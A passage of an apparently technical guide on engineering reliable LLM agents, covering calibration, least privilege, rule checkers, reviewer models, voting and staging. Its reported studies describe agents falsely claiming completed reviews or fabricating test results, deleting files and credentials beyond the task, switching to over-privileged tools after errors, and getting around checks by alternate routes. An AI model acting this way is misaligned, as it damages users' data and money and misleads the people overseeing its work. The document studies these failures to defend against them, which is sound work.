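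*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic argument, a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must produce false output on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions correctly and say "I don't know" to everything else. These claims can both be true, since such a program avoids errors by refusing nearly all requests. The argument that scoring encourages guessing is convincing as far as incentives go, but nobody has shown how much changing the scoring would reduce overconfidence.

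### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Xuan and colleagues built on a reward of this form, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence:

reward = y − λ × (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier penalty. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is highest when it reports a confidence of q = p, and both overconfidence and underconfidence lower it.

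With λ = 1, though, any answer given with zero confidence scores 0, whether it is right or wrong. The model could then avoid losses by answering badly and reporting zero confidence in every answer. The researchers tried a smaller λ and a different formula that always gives at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one.

The second formula gave the best results. Training reduced the ECE by up to 68% and raised the AUROC by up to 17% compared with the baselines, while accuracy remained competitive. A 17% increase would raise an AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70. Recalibration after training could not have produced that gain, so the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search. All the models were small, with three to seven billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), so how much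 large commercial models would gain is still unknown.

### False reports of completed work

Users usually see a closing message such as "Done" rather than a confidence score, and the message implies that the agent is sure of its work. Agents often sound sure when they are wrong, and the Replit agent's false statement about the rollback was an extreme case.

In the survey of 290 file accidents, Zhong and colleagues recorded the agent's reaction where it was known. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the damage and apologised, and in 11% it misreported what had happened, for example by producing fake test results or inventing recovery steps. These percentages cover only sessions where something had already gone wrong.

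*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured false reports during ordinary tasks. The researchers asked agents built on 12 current models to review a set of files, for example to check a payments service before release. All the files fitted into the models' context windows, and nothing in the task pressured the agent to hide anything. The researchers then compared each agent's report with the record of its tool calls. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

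In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. It explicitly claimed that its review was complete in 52.8% of these runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The combined share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Another language model sorted the reports into these categories, but ordinary code determined which files the agent had read.

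The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The false claim removed the user's reason to look again, though it didn't cause the misses.

Some AI companies now track this problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims that a task is complete, and one card warns that Opus 5 may pass on claims from its subagents (helper agents that do part of the work) without checking them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

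Agents seem to be more trustworthy when they admit failure than when they claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, checked the agents' final reports against the record of their work. The record did not support nine of the reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. These numbers are small, but they suggest that it is sensible to accept an agent's report of failure and check its report of success.

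Passing tests are not a sufficient check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". The tests had checked the code but did not check the upload. The agent had uploaded its changes to the wrong place, so the change the user had asked for never arrived.

Comparing the report with the log would not be enough for the refund agent either, since its email accurately described the mistaken refund.

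## Limiting what the agent is able to do

An agent whose database login only permits reading cannot delete the database, however confident it is. The login works the same way on the agent's good runs and its bad ones, so it protects the data even if a tester has misjudged how reliable the agent is. Security engineers call the principle behind such limits least privilege, which means that every person or program gets only the access its task requires. A developer can apply it to an agent in four steps:

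1. List every action that the agent's credentials permit, including those nobody intends it to take.
2. Rate each action by how easily someone can reverse it, how much it can reach and what a mistake would cost.
3. Remove every action that the task doesn't need.
4. Limit the remaining actions with software outside the model.

### Listing and rating the actions

The list should start from the credentials because they often allow more than the tools do, as the PocketOS token did. Suppose the shop's refund tool uses a payment key that can also charge saved cards and change the bank account that receives the shop's income, and the look-up tool uses a login that can also edit and delete orders. The model never sees the key or the login, so for now it can't use these extra powers. It could if a developer gave the agent a tool that runs arbitrary commands on the same server.

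Accounts and automated workflows often have more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had excess permissions. Most people and scripts never use the extra permissions, but an agent looking for a way around an obstacle might.

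To rate the actions, a developer can use a list from Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. It gives five ways in which a tool can be more powerful than a task requires:

- It uses administrator rights where a user's rights would do.
- It affects more people, records or systems than the request concerns.
- It makes a lasting change where a temporary one would do.
- It skips a validation or approval step.
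- It reveals more data than the task needs.

A language model can draft the ratings, but a person should check them. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, had a model rate 3,264 tools on a scale from 1 to 10. An independent person scored 150 of them, and 88% of those scores were within two points of the model's. The model and the person also sorted the tools into those that read, write or administer, and disagreed on 27. For 20 of these, the model chose "write" and the person chose "administer", so the model's ratings may have been too lenient.

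### How often agents go beyond a harmless task

Removing unneeded actions matters because agents can do more than people ask for. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, some project files and the only copy of the production passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

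Four coding agents, using six models, ran about 7,500 times in total on 500 scenarios with traps like this one. Ordinary code checked whether the agent had crossed a boundary fixed in advance. The agents did so in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. Sonnet 4.6 crossed the boundary in 27.7% of its runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. When people rechecked 50 of the runs, they found no missed violations, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

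A later study by much the same team, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reversed that ranking. It ran four agents with five models 10,000 times and found out-of-scope actions in 19.5% of runs. OpenHands had the worst average, at 36%, and its rate with Sonnet 4.6 was 42.8%. These rates are higher than everyday use would produce, because the test software steered its runs towards the types of scenario that caused the most violations and added mild pressure to the prompts or files. It also counted any file that the agent added or deleted without being asked. Both studies found that the harness made more difference than the model, but each found a different harness to be safest, so an organization has to test its own combination of harness and model.

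Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, looked for smaller oversteps as well. They built 7,400 tasks from 115 real code repositories, such as writing a function, moving a file or running a test, and scored agents on 11 measures. Four of the measures relied on a language model's judgement. The results included:

- When asked to write the code of a function, OpenHands with GPT-5 also changed the function's written description in 59% of cases. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2%.
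- On file-management tasks, an agent called smolagents deleted files without being asked in 24% of cases when it ran GPT-5.
- When asked only to run or test a function, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to the computer's setup, such as installing packages, in 53% of cases. Claude Code left unrequested files behind in 79%.

The study's highest figure, 98.5%, is the share of run-or-test tasks in which one agent read too few or too many files, so it doesn't measure excess changes. Many of the other oversteps are only clutter, and the models date from 2025. But the tasks were routine and contained no attack, so the results show that agents go beyond ordinary requests too.

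### Why an instruction is not a permission

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what it may do, and this helps. In a pilot set of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues tested the same prompts with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1% with one model and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. The effect is probably smaller in general, since it shrank to 2.6 percentage points when they tested the first model on the larger and more varied set.

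An instruction in the prompt changes how likely the model is to generate a harmful call, but if the model generates one anyway and the instruction is the only protection, the harness executes it. Permissions can prevent this. For example, if the database login has no right to delete, the database rejects every deletion, whatever the prompt contained.

In their survey of file accidents, Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the model ignored an instruction it had received and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of the context window. Ten reports involved both, so the total is 56. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that was no longer in its context. A harness can prevent that loss by adding the user's rules again after each compaction, though the model could still ignore them.

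Errors make agents more likely to use needlessly powerful tools. Yang and colleagues gave 11 models 544 tasks, each with six tools that could do the job. Three were ordinary and three were more powerful than necessary, for example because they wrote directly to a database and skipped its checks. The ordinary tools returned temporary errors at first. Six of the models each used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in 5 tasks on its first call, in 13 after one failed attempt, and in 35 after two. The credential mismatch at PocketOS was a similar obstacle.

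Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop them from choosing excessive tools. After such training, one small model's rate of doing so fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, and another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The requests in this test were legitimate, so the models had nothing to refuse.

Parkinson and colleagues repeated the test on eight models with two kinds of help: an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry after errors, and a label on each tool showing how powerful it was. Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, because most models tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one. The instruction and labels together worked best on Qwen3.5-397B, which completed 51% of the tasks without a powerful tool, up from 19%. It still used a powerful tool in 39% of the tasks.

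The test probably exaggerates how often this happens in everyday work, because every ordinary tool failed on the first call. When no tools failed, two of the smaller models used a powerful tool in only 8% and 6% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed just 20% of the tasks with the standard prompt, usually because it reported the errors and stopped instead of retrying. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32%.

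### Narrow tools instead of a general shell

A shell runs any command the agent writes, whereas a narrow tool does only one thing. Do and colleagues built a narrow tool that replaces the body of a single function and cannot change the rest of the file. They tested five such tools on two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with written rules. The table shows task failures separately from the average of the other ten measures, calculated from their published rates.

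| | smolagents, other misbehaviour | smolagents, failed tasks | OpenHands, other misbehaviour | OpenHands, failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.8% | 32% | 16.0% | 40% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.9% | 44% | 14.1% | 47% |
| All five narrow tools | 6.3% | 53% | 13.5% | 39% |
| Tools and rules chosen for each task | 4.3% | 24% | 11.1% | 25% |

The rules reduced misbehaviour slightly, but both agents failed more tasks. The narrow tools worked much better than the rules in smolagents and only a little better in OpenHands. But they made smolagents fail more than half of its tasks, which the paper attributes to the agent choosing the wrong tool from a longer list. When a second model picked only the tools and rules that each task needed, both agents misbehaved less and completed more. The failure rates are rough, because the language model that judged them agreed with people only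 72% of the time.

OpenHands improved less, partly because the agent could still make unrequested changes through its general file editor and shell. A narrow tool limits an agent only if the developer also removes the general one. The survey by Zhong and colleagues contains 77 reports of harnesses that restricted their built-in file tools but left the agent able to do the same things through the shell.

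That is easy for the refund agent, which doesn't need a shell. A coding agent without a shell could not build a project or run its tests unless someone had written a tool for each job. If the jobs are hard to predict, it makes more sense to keep the shell and limit what its commands can affect.

A developer can also set limits inside a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several places for these limits, including the arguments of a call, the data it returns and the access a helper agent inherits. The shop's look-up tool, for instance, could return the name, price and date of each item but not the customer's card details.

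### Why filters on commands are weak

Many harnesses compare each shell command with a list of forbidden or permitted patterns before running it. Zhong and colleagues counted 122 default rules of this kind, taking up 5,600 lines of code, in Microsoft's coding agent VS Code Copilot. They also found 52 reports in which such a filter failed because it checked the command's text rather than its effect.

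A command's text is a poor guide to what it will do. Many commands can delete the same file, and no list covers them all. The same command can also do different things depending on its arguments and the files it runs. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell treats "~" as shorthand for that directory. In the rebuilt Replit accident, the command that ran the project's tests wiped the database, and most filters would have good reason to allow that command.

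Controlling what a command can do avoids both problems. If the operating system protects a folder or the database login lacks delete permission, the wording of the command makes no difference. Filters are still useful as an early warning for common mistakes, but an important limit should not depend on one.

### Credentials, test systems and sandboxes

A scoped credential limits the agent to certain environments, certain actions or both. Limiting the environment alone is not always enough, because a token for the live environment may still allow every action there, including deletion. If a provider offers no credential limited to the right action, the developer can write a small service that holds the broad credential and accepts only the request the agent needs. Someone then has to update the service whenever the task changes.

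**Short-lived tokens.** Railway also offers a connection for agents in which the user signs in through a browser and chooses the projects the agent may reach. Its tokens expire soon and are not stored on disk, so another agent can't find one months later in an unrelated file. Until a token expires, though, it allows everything within its scope, and the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds. An agent can also call a permitted tool with the wrong argument, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. Long unattended jobs stop if nobody renews the token.

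**Separating test and live systems.** An agent that works on a copy of a system can damage only the copy, provided that the test machine holds no credentials for the live system. However, some faults appear only with live data. A read-only login to the live system often lets an agent diagnose them, though it can expose private information.

**Sandboxes.** A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox did not suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests, builds or access to the graphics chip, and the harness then offered to rerun the command without protection. Of the six coding agents the researchers compared, three left the sandbox off by default, one had none, and two turned it on but could fall back to running without it. Even inside the sandbox, agents could still delete the project's own files. A sandbox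 also would not have stopped the refund for the chair, because the agent needs to reach the payment API to do its job.

If limits are too strict, users may switch them off and end up with less protection. One user of Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring how often a limit blocks legitimate work and how much delay and effort it causes, as well as what it prevents. Users should be able to grant an extra permission for one task without turning off the other limits.

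### The refund agent's permissions

For the refund agent, the four steps might produce this table:

| Action the credentials permit | Can the shop reverse it? | Reach | Worst cost | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | No, a leak is permanent | All customers | Private data sent to a stranger | Only orders of the customer who wrote, without card details |
| Refund an order | Sometimes | One customer per call | The price of the order | $50 per order, 60 refunds an hour, original card only |
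| Send an email | No | Any address | A false promise or leaked data | Fixed template, customer's registered address only |
| Charge a saved card | Usually, by a refund | All customers | Many unauthorised charges | Remove |
| Edit or delete orders | Only from a backup | All orders | The whole order history | Remove by using a read-only login |
| Change the shop's bank account | Yes, but lost income may not return | The whole shop | All income until someone notices | Remove |

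The code that calls the payment API should enforce the $50 cap by rejecting any larger refund and passing the case to a clerk. The cap would have stopped the $180 refund for the chair and allowed the correct $40 refund for the lamp.

The cap should apply to the total refunded on each order. If it applied only to each call, an agent whose $180 refund had been rejected might try several smaller refunds on the same order, and all of them would go through. Agents often respond to an error by trying another way to complete the task, so this could happen without bad intent.

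The cap also has a cost. If one refund in five is for more than $50, a clerk has to handle 200 a day. At $5 of the clerk's time for each, the shop gives up $1,000 a day of the saving it wanted from the agent. A higher cap would reduce this cost but allow larger mistakes. (The section on deciding whether to deploy works out how the cap changes the expected loss.)

The hourly limit reduces losses when the agent gets stuck in a loop. The agent normally issues about 42 refunds an hour, so a limit of 60 leaves some room for busy periods while capping losses at $3,000 an hour. But a new model version that confuses orders at the normal pace, as in the first section's example, would never reach the limit, and a day of its refunds could cost up to $50,000. A cap on the daily total would reduce that, though it would also stop correct refunds once the agent reached it.

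Several errors remain possible within all these limits:

- The agent refunds the wrong one of two cheap items.
- A customer reports a broken chair and the agent refunds her $40 lamp.
- The agent refunds an item that the customer only asked a question about.
- The agent turns down a customer who is owed a refund.
- The email template correctly states the amount of a refund that the agent should not have made.

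In each of the first three, the agent makes a permitted call for a permitted amount to the right customer's card. Catching them requires comparing the call with what the customer wrote.

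## Checking a call before it takes effect

The harness can hold each tool call the model outputs and run checks on it before it is executed. It makes sense to start with the check that uses the fewest resources, because a call that fails it never reaches the others. The examples below leave out the $50 cap, which would have stopped the $180 refund for the chair only because the chair was expensive.

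### Format and live records

A format check compares the call with the tool's schema. It takes almost no compute and catches unknown tools, missing fields and text where a number belongs. But the refund for the chair passes this check, as the first section showed.

Next, before any money moves, ordinary code checks the arguments against the shop's database. It confirms that the order exists, that it belongs to the customer who wrote, that the amount is no more than she paid and that nobody has already refunded it. This takes one database query and catches invented order numbers, other people's orders and double refunds. The code should take the customer's identity from her login, not from an argument the model wrote. The refund for the chair passes this check too, since she did buy it for $180.

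Catching a false belief early matters because its effects can take a long time to appear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed agent runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its first symptom. In 90% of the failed runs from one system, Magentic-One, the agents did not use available evidence that contradicted the error. Code that compares a call's argument with the records uses such evidence every time.

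A record can also change after the check. If a clerk refunds the lamp by hand while the agent's call is on its way, the customer gets her money twice. To prevent this, the shop can mark the order as "refund in progress" in the same step as the check. Similarly, the rule checker in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) records each approved call before the tool runs, so an agent that gets no answer from the payment provider can't simply pay again. Rejecting every call whose records have changed would be too strict, as the title of *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) suggests. If someone has only corrected the customer's phone number, the refund is still right.

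### Business rules in ordinary code

A shop's policy also contains preconditions, which must be true before a call may run, such as that the customer received the item within the last 30 days. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for such rules. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and an action to take if the condition holds. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. A rule runs before every transfer and requires the user's confirmation if the recipient is outside the family. Other rules can stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the model reconsider.

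AgentSpec with hand-written rules stopped more than 90% of the unsafe programs that a coding agent tried to run. It also eliminated hazardous actions by an agent controlling a robot, though the robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The checks took milliseconds. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show that rules can express these risks, but not whether they would catch unfamiliar ones. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robot, 95.56% of what they flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards.

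Sankar and colleagues tested their checker on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with customer-service tasks from an airline, a retailer and a phone company. They wrote 45 rules in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs, and proved that the checker applies the rules exactly as written. Without the checker, agents built on five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, and with it they made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the checker only refused forbidden calls. When it also named the broken rule and gave the agent a hint, success was 70.9%, and the remaining drop was not statistically significant.

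The rules stopped 1,702 calls in the guarded runs, some for more than one reason:

- 572 lacked authority, mostly because the customer had not confirmed the change or did not own the order or account.
- 551 did not fit the agent's tools, nearly all of them attempts to use tools on the customer's own phone.
- 411 came too early, for example before the agent had verified who the customer was.
- 313 asked for something that the company's policy ruled out.

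The proof doesn't guarantee that the rules are right or complete. Sankar and colleagues wrote rules only for the parts of each policy that code could enforce. A language model then judged the transcripts against the full policy. It flagged 9.7% of sessions without the checker and 6.5% with the checker and its hints, although such a judge makes mistakes.

A rule can also miss a harmful action in another form. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt for ROGUE-AI, a check blocked the use of a saved password on a site the user had not named. When the site offered a button that reused the saved session, one model pressed it in one of three sessions. Across all five models, checks on tools, including caps and narrow credentials, limited harm to 26 of 730 sessions, but harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions in variants designed to get around them.

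Rules can also be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. If the refund agent's rules had the same false-alarm rate, they would send about 287 of the shop's 980 correct daily refunds to a clerk.

The refund for the chair would pass most shops' rules, because the customer bought it last week and the price is right. A rule enforcing the order menu suggested in the first section could stop it. If a customer has several orders that qualify for a refund, the tool refunds only the one she picked. Those customers have to answer an extra question. Sankar and colleagues apply the same idea to confirmations. Each one must come from a trusted screen, cover only the exact call that the customer saw, and work only once. The model can't meet the requirement by writing that the customer agreed.

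### Previewing the effects

A preview describes what a call will do before the call runs. Ordinary code should produce it from the call and the live records, because a model that has confused two orders may also describe the wrong one. For the refund agent, the preview might read "Refund $180.00 for one desk chair, order 58213". The call contained only the order number, but the preview names the item, so anyone who has read the customer's message would see that it is the wrong one.

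The same method works for larger actions. Many databases can carry out a deletion provisionally, count the affected rows and cancel it. A list of what "terraform destroy" was about to remove would have included Alexey Grigorev's course database.

A preview doesn't stop a mistaken call unless a person or program acts on it. The shop could show the preview to the customer or a clerk (see the section on when a person must approve). It could also return the preview to the agent and require a second call to proceed. This doesn't take up a person's time, but the agent that mixed up the orders might approve its own mistake.

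Previews also cover only the effects that code can work out in advance. Those effects are easy to work out for a refund or a database deletion, but much harder for a shell script that calls other programs. When they are hard to work out, it can be better to run the action on a copy first, as the next section explains.

### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer is a language model that reads a pending call and accepts or rejects it. Each review adds at least one model call, but the reviewer can compare the pending call with what the customer wrote, which none of the checks in ordinary code can do.

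*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gives a reviewer the whole conversation, the company's policy and a checklist for the tool being called. The reviewer marks each requirement as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it with a message about what is missing, such as the customer's agreement to the new price. Calls that only read data skip the review.

The researchers used the same model as agent and reviewer, so that any improvement could not be due to the reviewer being a stronger model. They ran 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench four times each and compared the reviewer with ToolGuard, an existing system that uses code to check the arguments of each call. The table shows each agent's pass^4.

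| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The reviewer improved each agent's results by three to six tasks. The results for all three agents together support a real effect, but there are too few tasks to be sure about any single agent. ToolGuard made two of the agents worse because it can't see the conversation and blocked many legitimate changes. On tasks that required a change, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^4 fell from 50% to 19%.

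The rules in LEANGUARD reduced task success much less, probably partly because people had reviewed and corrected them by hand, and partly because the rules received the customer's confirmation as a separate record. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measures.

A reviewer needs the conversation too. When Kang and colleagues removed it from the reviewer's input, no changes went through in 104 runs of tasks that required a change. At the shop, a reviewer that receives the customer's message and the preview will probably notice that she wrote about a lamp and the refund is for a chair, which it couldn't tell from the call and the refund policy alone.

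Reviewers still make mistakes. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested agents in episodes designed to lead to a policy violation. Claude Sonnet 5 made violating calls in 13% to 15% of the episodes, even with the policy in its prompt. A separate model trained as a guard reduced the rate to about 8%.

Because most refunds are correct, even a good reviewer will mainly stop correct ones. Suppose it catches 16 of the shop's 20 wrong refunds a day and also blocks 5% of the 980 correct ones. A clerk then has to check 65 refunds, of which 49 are correct. At $5 of the clerk's time per refund, this costs $325 a day and prevents $3,200 in losses, so the reviewer is worth having as long as its own calls are cheap. If a wrong refund cost the shop $10 instead of $200, the reviewer would prevent only $160 in losses a day, which is less than the cost of the clerk's time.

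### Warning the agent about a hazard

The harness can add a warning to the tool output that the agent reads before it decides, instead of blocking the call. Wang and colleagues tested this on replications of incidents. For each of five models, they chose the 7 to 11 replications in which that model had caused harm in at least two of three earlier sessions. They then made one change at a time. For example, the full warning in the Replit replication was that the tests drop the production database.

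| Change | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note of the same length as the full warning, after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note that states the fact but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| Full warning that names the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |
| The user's rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |

The full warning reduced harm for all five models. It worked best for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions (reported as 2%), compared with 58% when the note left out the consequence. The neutral note had little effect, so the warning works because of its content, not because it interrupts the model.

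The agents often had the relevant facts but didn't treat them as signs of danger. Wang and colleagues had another model read 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, a tool output had shown the hazard before the harm occurred, but the agent never named it in its own text before acting. Spelling out the consequence probably helps for this reason.

The best position for a warning varies. The researchers replayed the harmful step in 208 sessions. In 19 of them, a warning in the first tool output at least halved the harm, but a warning just before the step did not. In six others, only the warning just before the step at least halved the harm. A developer can easily put the warning in both places.

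People can write specific warnings only about hazards they already know about. Wang and colleagues could write precise warnings because the accidents had already happened. Jer Crane did not know that PocketOS's token could delete a volume, so he could not have warned the agent about it. A developer who knows that the tests wipe the live database should usually give the tests their own database rather than rely on a warning. Specific warnings are therefore most useful for known hazards that nobody can remove soon.

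Code can also generate some warnings from live data, even for accidents nobody foresaw. A deletion tool could warn that a volume has handled 4,000 requests in the past hour and that deleting it will also delete its backups. That warning would have contradicted the PocketOS agent's apparent assumption that only staging used the volume.

### Repeated sampling and voting

The repeated answers that can serve as a confidence score can also decide which call to make, if the harness executes the most common one. If each answer is right with a probability of 90% and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

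0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Taking the majority of three answers lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8% if their errors are independent, but it takes three times as much computation. If the three answers always share the same errors, the error rate stays at 10%.

Voting does help the version of the refund agent that picks the lamp 60% of the time, but large gains take many votes. A majority of three picks the lamp 65% of the time. If the harness collects answers until one order leads by 12 votes, the vote picks the lamp more than 99% of the time, but this takes about 59 answers per refund on average.

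Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. They measured the overlap between two voters' errors on a scale where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the voters err together. When the same model answered repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, the median overlap was 1.00, and taking a majority vote of three answers gained almost nothing.

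Models from different families did better, but their average was still about 0.6. Li and Hai show that such shared errors leave a minimum error rate that no number of votes can remove. For equally good voters with accuracy p and correlation ρ, it is

minimum error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, the minimum is 4.9%. By this estimate, an unlimited number of models from different families would make more errors than three truly independent voters.

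Changing the number of votes required can help more than adding voters. Li and Hai's improvement over simple majorities came mostly from setting this number according to the cost of each kind of mistake. A wrong refund costs the shop 40 times as much as a clerk's check, so the shop should probably require all three votes to agree, and send the other cases to a clerk. If the votes are independent and each is 90% accurate, all three would be wrong at most once in 1,000 refunds, but about 27% of refunds would go to the clerk.

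Agreement between different models can be misleading too. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models whether a coding task would succeed, before any work on it began. All three gave the same answer on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared answers were correct. When the models looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. The models' shared optimism explains much of the result, which shows that agreement can come from a common bias. However, the models were predicting success, not voting on an action.

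Before relying on votes, a developer can measure how often two models fail on the same test tasks. If each model fails on 10% of the tasks and their errors are independent, both will fail on about 1%. If they fail together on 8%, the second vote adds little.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked very well in at least one experiment. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that makes one error in 1,000 moves would make about 1,050 errors.

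MAKER divided the work as finely as possible:

1. Each model call handled a single move. The prompt contained the rules, the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position.
2. The harness discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or not in exactly the right format, and asked again.
3. The harness collected answers until one led every other by three votes. It then passed the new position to the next call.

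If each answer is right with probability p, the winner needs a lead of k votes and there are s steps, Meyerson and colleagues estimate the chance of finishing without an error as

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

If each vote has a 0.999 probability of being correct, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing a million steps without an error, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only slowly as the task gets longer. In the actual run, GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, solved the puzzle without an error. It had to produce at least three million answers, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

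Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them, along with badly formatted answers, still mattered because it removed some of the errors that voting handles worst. These were moves on which the first two answers were both wrong, which happened more often than chance would explain.

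The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out, and each step needed only the position of the disks. Each step also had one right answer, so code could compare votes exactly, and the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the required lead in votes before the full run. Unlike the repeated answers in Li and Hai's study, the errors were mostly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. This is probably because the model could do each step and only occasionally slipped, whereas the screening tasks in Li and Hai's study exposed gaps in knowledge or judgement that persist from one answer to the next.

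Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether a long chain of model calls could be made reliable. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the models also had to divide up the task themselves. A later theoretical paper, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), treats MAKER as an example of how small, checked steps can keep errors from building up. It adds that MAKER resembles its theory only in structure, because the theory assumes checks that are always sound, whereas MAKER relies on random votes.

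For an agent with tools, voting is most promising for small, repetitive steps with one right answer, such as copying amounts from thousands of invoices. Most of the harmful choices that Wang and colleagues replayed were repeatable, so voting would not have corrected them. If the refund agent misreads an unclear message the same way each time, the shop will learn more by asking the customer than by adding votes.

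## Making actions reversible

Some wrong calls will pass every check, and the harm they do depends on whether someone can still undo them. Whether someone can undo a change to a file or database depends mostly on preparation. Payments and messages are harder to undo because they have already reached other people by the time anyone notices the mistake.

### Staging file changes

Staging means holding an agent's changes apart from the live system until someone accepts them. YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built after their survey of 290 public reports, does this for all the files an agent can reach on a Linux computer:

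1. The agent runs a command as usual. YoloFS writes the changes to a separate store. The agent sees the changed files, but the real ones stay as they were.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot (a record of the state at that moment) and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
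4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent cannot accept its own changes.

Undoing changes doesn't help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS also controls access. The user can set a rule for any file or folder. If a command tries to open a file with the rule "ask", YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file. It refuses access if the user doesn't answer. Because the question is about a specific file, the user doesn't have to work out what a long script would do.

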